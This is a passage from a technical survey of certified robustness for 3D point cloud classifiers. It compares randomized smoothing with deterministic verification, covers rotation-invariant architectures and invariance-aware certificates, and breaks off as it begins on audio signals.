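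The tapering results also show that shifting a parameter can differ greatly from attacking the input. CurveNet's average radius on ModelNet40 is 1.09. An attack with b = 1.09 would shrink the slice at height −0.92 to a single point, and no later taper could widen it again. The certificate's vote instead adds the random taper to the shift and applies the sum to the original cloud, so a random taper of −1 gives a total of only 0.09 and leaves the cloud close to its original shape. The tapering curves don't measure how a system classifies a cloud that arrives already tapered, so their slow decline can't show that point cloud networks have some inherent robustness to tapering, which is how Pérez and colleagues interpret it.

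The other radii are hard to compare across deformations because their parameters have different meanings, so 0.1 for an affine map is not equivalent to 0.1 for a shear. This complicates Pérez and colleagues' observation that certified accuracy falls faster for deformations with more parameters. Comparisons within one family are safer. PointNet's radius for affine maps on ModelNet40 rises from 0.06 to 0.13 when translation is left out, which suggests that shifts cause much of its weakness. Centring would remove a pure shift, so this weakness matters mainly if the attack happens after preprocessing.

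3DeformRS also suggests that a network with certified robustness to affine maps would presumably withstand combinations of the other deformations. This can be true only for affine deformations. Twisting and tapering are not affine, because the rotation or scaling they apply varies with height.

The largest radius for displacements of individual points is 0.10, which corresponds to a worst-case rotation of about 0.2°. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet has the best result for these displacements but the worst for most other deformations. A network that withstands small movements of individual points may therefore still be sensitive to changes in the whole shape.

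### Training on deformed objects

PointNet's result for z-rotation led Pérez and colleagues to directly test the effect of training on deformed data. They trained PointNet++ and DGCNN on ModelNet40 with random z-rotations, xyz-rotations, translations or twists, one type at a time, and then certified each network against all four. Training on a deformation clearly increased certified accuracy for that deformation, and usually increased it for the others too. For example, training on twists helped against rotation.

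Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The first row of the table gives the accuracy without augmentation, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Deformation in training | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| z-rotation | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| xyz-rotation | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Translation | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Twisting | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The largest loss, 0.4 points, is about ten of the 2,468 test objects and could easily be due to chance. The gains for DGCNN are larger, but confirming them would require repeating the experiment with different random seeds.

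How much robustness carries over from one deformation to another seems to depend on how each moves the points. Twisting and z-rotation both turn each point about the z-axis and leave its height unchanged, so training on one partly prepares a network for the other. Rotations that tilt the cloud, such as xz-rotations, change the heights. This would explain why training PointNet on z-rotations went with a high radius for twisting but did not help against xz-rotations. Pérez and colleagues warn that augmentation can fail to generalize even to similar deformations.

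### A different noise level for each object

Every average radius in the benchmark combines results from several noise levels. The best level varies between objects because some remain recognizable under stronger noise than others. Pérez and colleagues certify the test set separately at each level, then combine the results. Their code documentation lists twenty such runs for one z-rotation curve.

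Pérez and colleagues describe the combination of noise levels in two ways. In their comparison with 3DCertify, they keep each object's largest radius over up to 18 levels. In an appendix, they take the highest certified accuracy at each radius. If one of two objects reaches a radius of 1 only with weak noise and the other only with strong noise, the first method gives a certified accuracy of 100% at that radius, while the second gives 50%.

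Each noise level defines a separate smoothed classifier, and a certificate for one does not apply to the others. A deployed system could try every level and use the one with the largest radius, but it would have to choose based on the cloud it receives. An attack might change that choice, and the newly chosen classifier might give a different answer even if each classifier is stable on its own. The averages therefore describe a collection of classifiers, and a system with one fixed level may do worse.

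An operator can avoid this by choosing one level on separate labelled data and using it for every object. The highest certified accuracy at a given radius is then roughly what the best fixed level could achieve at that radius. But the best level may vary with the radius, so the area under the curve of these highest accuracies can exceed the average certified radius of any single classifier.

Picking the largest of several radii also weakens the statistical guarantee. With twenty levels and a failure probability of 0.1% for each, the chance that at least one radius is too large can reach 2% per object. Dividing the failure probability by twenty restores the original guarantee and lowers the Gaussian radius only slightly, from 2.46σ to 2.33σ for 1,000 unanimous votes. Pérez and colleagues found that the average radius for xyz-rotation stayed at about 0.22 for failure probabilities from 0.01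 down to 0.00001, so the correction would hardly change their results.

PointNet's z-rotation result on ModelNet40 depends little on the choice of noise level. If about 86% of the objects are classified correctly, as without smoothing, an average certified radius of 2.64 radians over all objects means an average of about 176° for the correctly classified ones. A radius cannot exceed λ, so nearly all of these objects must have had noise over almost the full circle. A single classifier with λ = 180° would give nearly the same average.

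## Statistical certificates compared with deterministic verification

A deterministic verifier proves that an ordinary network, without any voting, gives the same answer for every transformation in a range. Lorenz and colleagues introduced the first such verifier for point clouds, 3DCertify, in 2021. It is the baseline for the two smoothing methods from 2022, 3DeformRS and TPC. For z-rotations of clouds with 64 points, 3DCertify certifies about as many objects as smoothing. It certifies fewer on larger clouds, and it takes far more computation.

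### Linear bounds on the coordinates

3DCertify first encloses all the transformed clouds in a simple shape, then bounds the network's output for every input in that shape. The simplest shape is a box that gives each coordinate its own range. But a single angle moves all the points together, so the box also contains many clouds that no rotation produces. 3DCertify excludes most of these clouds by using bounds that depend linearly on the angle.

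The bounds come from a first-order Taylor expansion. After a z-rotation by θ, the x-coordinate of a point is

x cos θ − y sin θ = x − yθ + R, with R = ½(−x cos ξ + y sin ξ)θ²

for some angle ξ between 0 and θ. Inserting the full ranges of ξ and θ gives a lower and an upper limit for R, and so two parallel lines that enclose the coordinate. For the point (1, 0, 0) and rotations up to ±20°, R lies between −0.061 and 0. The gap between the lines grows with the square of the range, so for ±1° it is only 0.00015.

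The expansion requires only second derivatives, so it also works for twisting, tapering and any combination of these transformations. The transformations do not need to compose. For a shear, R is zero and the bounds are exact.

Lorenz and colleagues call this version Taylor3D. They also tested DeepG3D, which finds nearly optimal lines by sampling and optimization. The two certify almost the same share of objects in most tests, but Taylor3D is much faster. For a twist combined with a taper and a rotation, it computed the bounds in 65 milliseconds, compared with 65 seconds for DeepG3D. Chu and colleagues use the name DeepG3D for the whole system, even for results that come from Taylor3D.

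Linear bounds certify far more objects than boxes do. For z-rotations of up to ±60°, linear bounds certified 95.7% of the correctly classified objects, compared with 54.3% for boxes. For three successive rotations of up to ±5° each, linear bounds certified 58.7%, while boxes certified none.

### Precision lost inside the network

A general-purpose verifier, usually DeepPoly, then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. Most layers end in an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. If the bounds allow a value to be either positive or negative, DeepPoly encloses this function between two straight lines, so the bounds again include values that cannot occur. The proof succeeds if the final bounds guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class. If the bounds are too loose, the proof fails even when the network is robust.

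For shearing, 3DCertify's bounds on the point coordinates are exact, so any imprecision comes from bounding the network itself. 3DCertify certified only 93.5% of objects at a shear of 0.02 and 70.7% at 0.03. Some of these networks' predictions may change at those shears, but loose bounds are the more likely cause of the failures, since 3DeformRS gave a smoothed PointNet an average certified radius of 0.42 for shearing.

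Much of the loss occurs at the max-pooling layer, where PointNet keeps the largest value of each feature over all points. DeepPoly's upper bound for this maximum is a constant, the highest value any input could reach, so the bound no longer depends on the angle. Suppose one input lies between −1 and 0.25 and another, x₂, lies between 0 and 1. DeepPoly then bounds the maximum by 1, whatever x₂ is. 3DCertify uses the bound 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which falls to 0.25 when x₂ is 0.

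To find such bounds, 3DCertify computes the convex hull of the cases in which each input is the largest. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify pools them in small groups, then pools the results. Lorenz and colleagues certified 93.5% of objects with groups of 4, 8 and 12, but the average running time rose from 56 to 119 seconds.

Average pooling avoids the problem because DeepPoly can represent an average exactly. In a test with 256 points per object, where every coordinate could move independently by up to 0.01, 3DCertify certified 43.7% of objects for an adversarially trained network with average pooling and 3.2% for one with max pooling. The network with average pooling was about 5 percentage points less accurate.

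The other remedy is to split the range of angles. Cutting ±20° into 20 pieces of 2° makes the gap between the lines 400 times smaller. 3DCertify verifies each piece separately and certifies an object if every piece passes. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of angles, as it does for TPC's grids. With pieces of 2°, three turns of ±5° take 125 runs, and three turns of ±10° would take 1,000.

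### What each guarantee covers

A 3DCertify proof holds with certainty and applies to the original network, which classifies a cloud in one run. The smoothing certificates in these comparisons hold with 99.9% confidence and apply to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs for each prediction. An operator who can certify a fixed set of objects in advance may therefore accept slow verification to get fast predictions.

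A verifier needs bounds for every type of layer, whereas smoothing works with any architecture. 3DCertify has no efficient bounds for T-Nets, the small subnetworks PointNet uses to align the cloud before classification, so Lorenz and colleagues left T-Nets out of their networks even though they improve accuracy.

A verifier also cannot certify more robustness than the network has. Lorenz and colleagues cite an earlier attack that succeeded 95% of the time with 3D rotations of no more than 2.81°. If such an attack works on an object, no valid certificate for the network can cover larger rotations of that object. This limit does not apply to smoothing because voting produces a different classifier, which may be more stable than the original network.

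### More points on the same network

Pérez and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by applying 3DeformRS to the same trained PointNets that 3DCertify had used. Each cloud size has its own network, and the attack is a z-rotation of up to ±3°. The figures are percentages of the correctly classified objects in a random sample of 100 test objects.

| Points | DeepPoly's own pooling bound | 3DCertify | 3DeformRS |
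|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 32 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| 64 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 97.8 |
| 128 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 100 |
| 256 | 51.1 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 512 | 39.3 | 49.4 | 97.8 |
| 1,024 | 28.1 | 37.1 | 100 |

3DCertify falls from 97.5% on 16-point clouds to 37.1% on 1,024-point clouds, while 3DeformRS stays above 97%. Both methods certify the same networks, so training cannot explain the difference. With more points, the pooling layer has more inputs and 3DCertify's bounds for it become looser, whereas the smoothing certificate from 3DeformRS depends only on the vote.

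However, the 3DCertify results in this table come from runs without splitting. In an appendix, Pérez and colleagues report that with pieces of 2°, 3DCertify certifies 99% at 64 points, slightly more than 3DeformRS. They do not report a split run at 1,024 points, but splitting would probably raise the 37.1% there too, with about three times as much computation. 3DeformRS also had the advantage of choosing the best of up to 18 noise levels for each object.

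Training can also prevent the decline. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network for 2,048 points with interval bound propagation, a method that keeps the verifier's bounds tight during training. 3DCertify certified 94.9% of the correctly classified objects against independent changes of up to 0.01 in every coordinate. However, the network's accuracy on unperturbed objects was lower, at 77.4%, compared with about 86% for normally trained networks with 64 or 256 points.

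TPC shows the same contrast between small and large clouds, but Chu and colleagues use a different measure, certified accuracy, which counts misclassified objects as failures. For ±3° and 1,024 points, they report 90.5% for TPC and 32.3% for 3DCertify. The 3DCertify figure is the 37.1% from the table multiplied by the network's ordinary accuracy of about 87%. The 90.5% for TPC therefore does not mean that TPC performs worse than 3DeformRS, which reaches 100%.

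### Running times

Pérez and colleagues report that 3DCertify, with 64 points and the rotation range split into 2° pieces, took about 13,000 seconds on a CPU for rotations up to ±1° and 89,000 seconds for ±10°. If these times cover the whole sample of 100 objects, that is about 2 minutes per object for ±1° and 15 minutes for ±10°. The paper's main text describes the reported times as being for z-rotation, but the appendix lists them under rotation about the x- and y-axes. The only time listed for z-rotation is 32,832 seconds for ±3°, compared with 39,000 for the other two axes.

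3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level σ on the same CPU, and about 7 seconds on a GPU. The time does not depend on the angle, because one vote gives each object a certified radius. 3DCertify only checks whether a given range can be verified, so every new range needs another run.

Randomized smoothing's speed advantage over 3DCertify depends on how many noise levels the evaluator tries. With one level, smoothing is over 300 times faster for rotations of ±1° and over 2,000 times faster for ±10°. With 18 levels, it is about 19 and 124 times faster, respectively. Pérez and colleagues claim a speed-up of only 3 to 20 times because they allow for 100 levels, a number they call arguably unnecessary.

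Some published 3DCertify times are much shorter, but they cover only the bounds on the coordinates. Taylor3D computes these in about 0.1 seconds for a z-rotation of 300,000 points, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest using it where a system needs instant feedback. Carrying the bounds through the network takes much longer. In the test of pooling groups, it took about a minute or more for only 64 points, without splitting.

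### Why the gaps in the TPC paper are larger

Chu and colleagues report much larger gains over 3DCertify, such as 83.8% compared with 20.3% for twists up to ±20°. They trained their own networks for each transformation and calculated the baseline from the scores published by Lorenz and colleagues. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for 64 points, and the last column shows whether 3DCertify split the range.

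| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | ±20° | 84.2 | 81.8 | yes |
| z-rotation | ±60° | 83.8 | 81.0 | yes |
| Three turns | ±2° each | 81.4 | 61.6 | yes |
| Three turns | ±5° each | 69.2 | 49.6 | yes |
| z-shear | 0.03 | 83.4 | 59.8 | apparently not |
| z-twist | ±20° | 83.8 | 20.3 | apparently not |
| z-taper | ±0.1 | 78.1 | 69.0 | apparently not |
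| z-taper | ±0.2 | 76.5 | 23.9 | apparently not |
| Twist with taper and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1 | 4.6 | apparently not |
| Change in each coordinate | 0.01 | 64.4 | 70.9 | – |

Lorenz and colleagues do not mention splitting for the results marked "apparently not". In one of these, they certified only 8.7% for three turns of ±1.5°, whereas with splitting they certified about 70% even at ±2°. The results apparently obtained without splitting are therefore weak evidence of what the verifier could achieve with more computation.

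For z-rotation, where 3DCertify did split the range, the gap is under 3 percentage points and could be due to chance, since the standard error for a sample of 100 objects is nearly 4 points. The gap also depends on how 3DCertify's published percentages are converted to certified accuracy. Those for 64-point clouds are all multiples of 1/92, so the network evidently classified 92 of the 100 objects correctly. The 96.7% for ±20° then corresponds to 89 certified objects, a certified accuracy of 89% on that sample, which is higher than TPC's 84.2%. Chu and colleagues instead multiplied 96.7% by an accuracy of about 84.6%, presumably from a larger test set, and obtained 81.8%. Their figure may be the better estimate for new objects, but the comparison does not establish that either method has higher certified accuracy.

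The certified ratios are even harder to compare. For ±20°, Chu and colleagues list 99.0% for TPC and 96.7% for 3DCertify. TPC's ratio includes objects with a stable but wrong classification, while 3DCertify's covers only correctly classified objects.

The gap for twisting may reflect differences in the certification method, the splitting and the training. Chu and colleagues trained on random twists, whereas Lorenz and colleagues describe training only on random z-rotations. Training on twists is probably not the main cause of the gap. Pérez and colleagues smoothed a PointNet from the 3DCertify code that was also trained with z-rotations, and its average certified radius for twisting was 2.48 radians (142°). An average this high would be unlikely if most objects had a radius below 20°.

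Splitting could account for much of the gap. A twist turns no point further than a rotation with the same parameter does, so the linear bounds on the coordinates are at least as tight. With pieces of 2°, the twisting score might come close to the rotation score if the network recognizes the twisted objects. Running 3DCertify with splitting on TPC's networks would separate the three effects, but neither group reports such a test.

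The ranges also differ slightly. For shearing, the 3DCertify baseline lets each of the two parameters reach 0.03, while TPC limits their Euclidean norm to 0.03, so TPC covers only the circle inside 3DCertify's square.

3DCertify does better than coordinate smoothing in the last row of the table, where every coordinate can change independently by up to 0.01 and the network was trained with interval bounds. For 256 points, its lead grows to 67.0% against 47.0%. Coordinate smoothing does badly because it has to cover the case in which every coordinate changes by the full 0.01, which gives a total Euclidean displacement of 0.14 for 64 points and 0.28 for 256. Without robust training, 3DCertify certified no objects against the same changes, so the choice of training can determine which method looks better.

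The three-turn results are harder to dismiss because 3DCertify split the range and still scored about 20 points lower than TPC. But the two methods again used different networks, and TPC's certificate needs a large grid of votes for each object.

### Newer verifiers

Later work has removed some of 3DCertify's limitations. *3DVerifier* (2022) can verify a full PointNet, including its alignment network. In the paper's experiments, the alignment network raised the accuracy of 13-layer models from 74.1% to 81.3% and hardly changed the verification time.

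A simpler bound for max pooling comes from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest upper limit uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lower limit, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper limit. Unless xᵢ is certain to be the largest input, their bound is

max ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

In the earlier two-input example, this gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same line as 3DCertify, but without computing a convex hull. Xiao and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 5.13 times over 3DCertify and certified bounds up to 39.9% larger. The bound can replace the pooling step in 3DCertify, but their PointNet experiments cover independent point displacements, not rotations.

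A short search found no deterministic verifier after 3DCertify with published results for rotated point clouds, so the comparisons for rotation still date from 2021 and 2022. It is still unknown how much splitting and the faster pooling bound would raise 3DCertify's 37.1% at 1,024 points.

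## Classifiers that ignore rotation by construction

A classifier needs no rotation certificate if rotating the object cannot change its output. Such a classifier f is *rotation-invariant*, meaning f(Rx) = f(x) for every cloud x and rotation R, where Rx is the rotated cloud. Its certified accuracy against rotations about all axes equals its ordinary accuracy, without any grid or noise. Designers can build one by using features that rotation leaves unchanged, aligning every cloud to a standard pose, or averaging over all rotations.

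### Features from distances and angles

Rotating a point cloud preserves the distances between its points and the angles between the lines that join them, so a network that receives only these quantities is rotation-invariant whatever its weights. According to the overview in *Local-consistent Transformation Learning for Rotation-invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2024), RI-CNN describes local neighbourhoods by four-dimensional features made of distances and angles, while SGMNet connects every pair of points in a neighbourhood. Other networks attach a coordinate system, called a *local reference frame*, to each neighbourhood. These methods often lose the relative orientation of the neighbourhoods, and some add hand-crafted features to restore it.

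Vector Neurons replace the single numbers inside a network with 3D vectors that rotate with the object, which makes the network *equivariant*. The network discards directions only at the end, where it uses just the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them to give an invariant answer.

Features built from distances alone also ignore reflection, so they cannot distinguish a left shoe from a right one. Local features are sensitive to noise. For example, if 1,024 points lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1, neighbours are about 0.11 apart, and moving one point sideways by 0.05 turns the line to its neighbour by about 24°.

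### Alignment to principal axes

The *principal axes* of a centred cloud are three perpendicular directions, ordered by how widely the points spread along them. If X is the table of coordinates, they are the eigenvectors of the 3×3 matrix XᵀX, and the eigenvalues measure the spread. Rotating the cloud by R changes this matrix to R(XᵀX)Rᵀ, so the axes turn with the object. PCA alignment cancels the rotation by expressing the points in these axes.

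However, an axis has no front or back, so each eigenvector can point either way. Of the eight possible sign combinations, four are proper rotations and four mirror the object. *A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) points out that standard software returns only one of the four proper poses, and that the pose returned depends on how the input was turned. A network that uses this single pose is not invariant, because rotating the object can flip the aligned cloud by 180°.

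Running the network on all four poses and averaging the outputs solves this problem, since every rotated copy of the object has the same four poses. Frame averaging, which *LexiCan* (2026) reviews, does this. Another option is to choose the signs by a rule. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (2025) computes a number for each of the first two axes, uses its sign to pick the axis's direction, and sets the third axis so that the result is a proper rotation. When either number is close to zero, a tiny displacement of the points can reverse its axis.

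Ties between eigenvalues cause a different failure. A square tabletop spreads equally along its length, its width and its diagonals, so every horizontal direction is a principal axis. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a pure rotation still does no harm, but noise can turn the axes a long way. If two eigenvalues differ by d and noise adds an off-diagonal entry c to the matrix, the axes turn by ½ arctan(2c/d). With c = 0.005, this is 2.9° for d = 0.1 and 22.5° for d = 0.01. Averaging over signs does not help, because all the poses turn together.

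*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that any rule assigning a single pose to every cloud of more than three points in space must be discontinuous somewhere, so a better rule cannot eliminate such jumps entirely. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) attributes the weak results of some alignment methods to this discontinuity.

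### Averaging over all rotations

The third approach works with any base classifier f. It draws a rotation U uniformly from all 3D rotations, and pA(x) is the probability that f(Ux) = A. The smoothed classifier returns the class A with the highest pA(x). If an attacker first applies a rotation R to x, f receives URx instead of Ux, so the smoothed classifier's answer doesn't change if UR has the same distribution as U.

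U can be drawn by dividing four independent standard Gaussian numbers by the length of the vector they form. The result is a unit quaternion, a list of four numbers that encodes a 3D rotation. Combining U with R multiplies this quaternion by a fixed unit quaternion, which rotates it in four-dimensional space. Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction has the same distribution after any rotation, so UR has the same distribution as U. Therefore pA(Rx) = pA(x) for every class A and every rotation R. For rotations about a single axis, drawing the angle uniformly from the circle gives the same result, whereas noise that favours small rotations gives only a finite certified radius.

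As on the circle, the invariance holds for exact probabilities but not for a finite vote. If two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a vote over 1,000 rotations picks the less likely one about a quarter of the time. At 0.55 and 0.45, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' procedure controls this error by abstaining on close votes. With α = 0.001, the votes on a clean cloud and on its rotated copy return different classes with a probability of at most 0.2%, because two classes cannot both have a probability above one half. One of the votes may still abstain.

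Reusing the same 1,000 rotations for every input removes the randomness but not the dependence on orientation, because the attack turns this list into a different one. A fixed list protects only against attacks that map it to itself. For example, the 24 rotational symmetries of a cube protect only against those same 24 rotations. The four principal poses avoid this limitation because they are computed from the cloud.

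### What invariance costs

A rotation-invariant classifier cannot use orientation where it carries meaning, so it cannot distinguish an upright lamp from a fallen one, or a 6 from a 9. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann) merges 6 and 9 into one class in its experiments with handwritten digits.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured other drawbacks in 2026, using ten ModelNet40 categories and 300 test objects. In the table, accuracy on corrupted clouds is the average over 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and missing parts. *Noise drift* is how much the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of the clean and noisy object falls when σ rises from 0.005 to 0.05, so lower is better.

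| Network | Ignores rotation by design | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted clouds | Noise drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | no | 89.9% | 66.3% | 0.143 |
| PointNet++ | no | 89.0% | 75.6% | 0.454 |
| DGCNN | no | 93.4% | 80.6% | 0.105 |
| PointMLP | no | 92.3% | 76.2% | 0.264 |
| PointTransformer | no | 93.1% | 77.8% | 0.149 |
| RIConv | yes | 91.0% | 73.2% | 0.447 |
| RIConv++ | yes | 90.1% | 77.5% | 0.537 |
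| RISurConv | yes | 89.2% | 69.1% | 0.529 |
| VN-PointNet | yes | 87.7% | 60.1% | 0.332 |
| VN-DGCNN | yes | 87.4% | 64.6% | 0.154 |

The most direct comparisons are of PointNet with VN-PointNet and of DGCNN with VN-DGCNN, their Vector Neuron versions. Clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower for VN-PointNet than for PointNet, and 6.0 points lower for VN-DGCNN than for DGCNN. With 300 objects, the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

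The three networks with local invariant features (RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv) are among the most sensitive to noise, and Chowdhury and colleagues report a similar drawback for PCA alignment. On ScanObjectNN, the three networks have a drift of 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.49 for PointNet and 0.37 for DGCNN. PointNet++ has the highest drift, 0.84, although it has no built-in invariance.

Training can remove part of this weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained every network to produce similar representations for clean, rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies of an object. RIConv++ then reached 93.8% accuracy on clean clouds and 82.3% on corrupted ones, close to PointMLP's 94.3% and 82.3%. On noisy clouds, the accuracy of RIConv++ rose by 45 to 53 percentage points, depending on how they predicted the class from the representation.

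Ordinary networks can also learn to handle rotation. After training with a much wider range of rotations, PointMLP scored on average 3.7 points below RIConv++ across 144 combinations of axis and angle, and at most 6.7 points below. However, the wider range reduced DGCNN's clean accuracy from 95.0% to 84.7%. Without a certificate, testing 144 rotations also doesn't guarantee how a network will perform on the rotations in between.

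The same test raises doubts about how exact the built-in invariance is. Papers on rotation-invariant networks usually report three settings: training and testing with z-rotations, training with z-rotations and testing with arbitrary rotations, and training and testing with arbitrary rotations. *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (2025) is one example. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to check for exact invariance, because an exactly invariant classifier should not lose accuracy when the test rotations change.

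In Chowdhury and colleagues' test, the two Vector Neuron networks kept exactly the same accuracy at all 144 rotations, but RIConv++ varied between 90.7% and 94.7% on the same 300 objects. This 4-point spread means that the answer changed for at least 12 objects, although they read it as confirmation of exact invariance. Random subsampling inside the network could explain the changes, and would be harmless for smoothing as long as rotation leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unstable local axes could also explain them, but would undermine any guarantee that assumes invariance.

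### A larger certificate from the same vote

Rotation invariance alone does not protect against displaced points, but it extends a coordinate certificate to rotated clouds. Schuchardt and Günnemann published this result in 2022, using a rotation-invariant base classifier and adding Gaussian noise to the cloud's coordinates.

They first prove that the smoothed classifier is also invariant to rotation. When a cloud x is rotated by R and noise ε is added, the base classifier's input is Rx + ε, which equals R(x + R⁻¹ε). The outer R doesn't change the output, and R⁻¹ε has the same distribution as ε, so the base classifier predicts each class with the same probability for Rx as for x. The argument also holds for shifts, reflections and reorderings of the points.

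The *orbit-based certificate* therefore guarantees the answer for every cloud that some rotation can bring within a distance r of x, where r = σΦ⁻¹(pA) is the radius given by the vote. An attacker can turn the object by any angle about any axis, and also move its points by a total of less than r, without changing the answer. To check whether a particular cloud is covered, the evaluator uses the singular value decomposition of a 3×3 matrix to find the rotation that brings it closest to x, but the certificate does not require this step.

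In the earlier example with 64 points, coordinate noise alone covered a turn of only about 0.9°. If the base classifier is invariant, the same vote covers every rotation. Chu and colleagues' grid would need about 130 million votes to do that.

Aligning the input with PCA can make the base classifier ignore rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann align each noisy copy, run PointNet or DGCNN on all eight sign combinations and average the outputs. Four of the eight poses are mirrored, so these classifiers also ignore reflection. If two eigenvalues agree to within about one part in 100,000, the average covers all 48 combinations of signs and axis orders. An exact tie allows infinitely many choices of axes, so this does not fully resolve it, but Gaussian noise makes exact ties practically impossible. Near-ties still occur, and the axes can then swing between noisy copies, which can split the vote and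 reduce r.

### The tight certificate in two and three dimensions

The orbit-based certificate uses Cohen and colleagues' worst-case classifier, whose flat decision boundary is not rotation-invariant. Excluding such classifiers cannot weaken the guarantee and may strengthen it. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore search for the worst classifier among only the invariant ones, and obtain the strongest certificate that can be derived from pA and the invariance. This certificate is identical to the orbit-based one for shift invariance, but strictly stronger for rotation invariance unless the attack is a pure rotation.

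Let X be the clean cloud, X′ the attacked cloud and Z a noisy cloud. β_X(Z) is the average of exp(⟨RZ, X⟩/σ²) over all rotations R, where ⟨RZ, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. β_X(Z) is large if some rotation makes Z resemble X. The worst rotation-invariant classifier returns class A when β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) is at most a threshold κ, chosen so that A has probability pA when noise is added to X. The prediction is safe if A's probability is still above one half when noise is added to X′.

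For flat, two-dimensional clouds, the average has a closed form:

β_X(Z) = I₀(√(a² + b²)/σ²).

Here a is ⟨Z, X⟩, b is the same product after turning X by 90°, and I₀ is a modified Bessel function. The square root is the largest value that ⟨RZ, X⟩ can reach over all rotations. The only random numbers that matter are a and b for the clean cloud and a and b for the attacked one. These four are jointly Gaussian, so a computer can sample them instead of whole clouds and never has to run the network. It first bounds κ, then A's probability around X′. With the Holm correction, these two bounds and the one on pA all hold at once with 99.9% confidence.

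In three dimensions, the certificate has no practical closed form, so computing it requires numerical integration over rotations. With 10,000 samples per bound, a certificate takes about 6.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds in two dimensions. The certificate also depends on the direction in which the points move relative to the object, so a single radius cannot describe it.

### What the experiments gained

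The tight certificate helps most when the noise is much larger than the object. In an artificial two-dimensional example with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and a cloud of norm ‖X‖ = 0.01, the orbit-based certificate covers rescaling attacks that move the cloud by up to 0.4, while the tight one covers those up to 0.73.

Real clouds are in the opposite regime, where the noise is small relative to the cloud's length. The average length was 19.2 for ModelNet40 and 10.7 for the digits, while the smoothed classifiers stayed above 50% accuracy only for σ up to about 0.25. With so little noise, a single rotation dominates the average in β, and the worst invariant classifier behaves almost like one with a flat boundary after optimal alignment.

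Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this by moving the points randomly by a total of 0.1, with σ also 0.1, and then rotating the cloud by up to 10°. Both invariance-aware certificates stayed nearly constant across all angles, unlike ordinary coordinate certificates. The result was the same for digits rotated by up to 90°. With the statistically valid bound, they found no sample that only the tight certificate could certify, so the simpler certificate works practically as well at these noise levels.

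Its weak point is the base classifier, which has to recognize noisy point clouds. The networks with local invariant features in Chowdhury and colleagues' benchmark are poorly suited to this unless they are trained with noise.

### Outputs that turn with the object

Some outputs should turn with the object, such as the forces on a molecule's atoms. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) therefore turn the output back before measuring how much an attack has changed it. They prove that for a rotation-equivariant model, robustness to small displacements implies robustness to the same displacements combined with any rotation.

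This result applies only if smoothing preserves the equivariance. Adding Gaussian noise to the coordinates preserves it if the method combines the outputs by *center smoothing*, which returns the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of them. Schuchardt and colleagues applied this to DimeNet++, a network that predicts molecular forces. The average guaranteed limits on the change in its output were 2 to 13 times smaller than its average test errors. But the noise had a standard deviation of one femtometre, about a hundred-thousandth of the length of a typical chemical bond, so these guarantees cover only tiny displacements.

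*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues that equivariant networks also have better CLEVER scores, which estimate the smallest displacement that changes a prediction. Its theorem shows that the gradient of the classification margin has the same length at every rotated copy of an input. This makes robustness equal across orientations but not greater at any of them. CLEVER scores are also estimates from sampled gradients, not proven bounds.

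Smoothing certificates also exist for networks that predict the rotation itself. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies an equivariant network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been turned. The mean certified radius is 1.76 times that of an earlier smoothing method, and the radius is larger for 94 of 100 digits. The certificate treats the angle as an ordinary number between −180° and 180°, so a change from 179° to −179° counts as 358° instead of 2°.

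## Audio and time series

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, often 16,000 for each second of sound. A time series, such as a sensor's readings, has the same form. Changing the volume multiplies every sample by the same factor, so two volume changes combine exactly into one, as two rotations of a point do. Changing the timing often requires estimating values between samples, which causes the same kind of interpolation error as rotating an image.

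Few published certificates use this. In 2020, Fischer and colleagues certified recordings against volume changes. The other audio and time-series certificates below cover added noise, or any change that is small by some measure of the difference between two series.

### Which signal changes compose

| Change | Two in a row, in theory | What breaks this in a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (volume) | factors multiply, decibels add | clipping and rounding |
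| Circular shift by whole samples | shifts add | nothing |
| Shift with lost edges | shifts add only in the same direction | samples pushed out of the recording |
| Delay by a fraction of a sample | delays add | interpolation between samples |
| Change of speed | factors multiply | interpolation, lost high frequencies, lost ends |
| Change of pitch at constant length | no exact rule in general | processing in short overlapping frames |
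| Time warping | another warp, but parameters rarely add | interpolation, lost detail |

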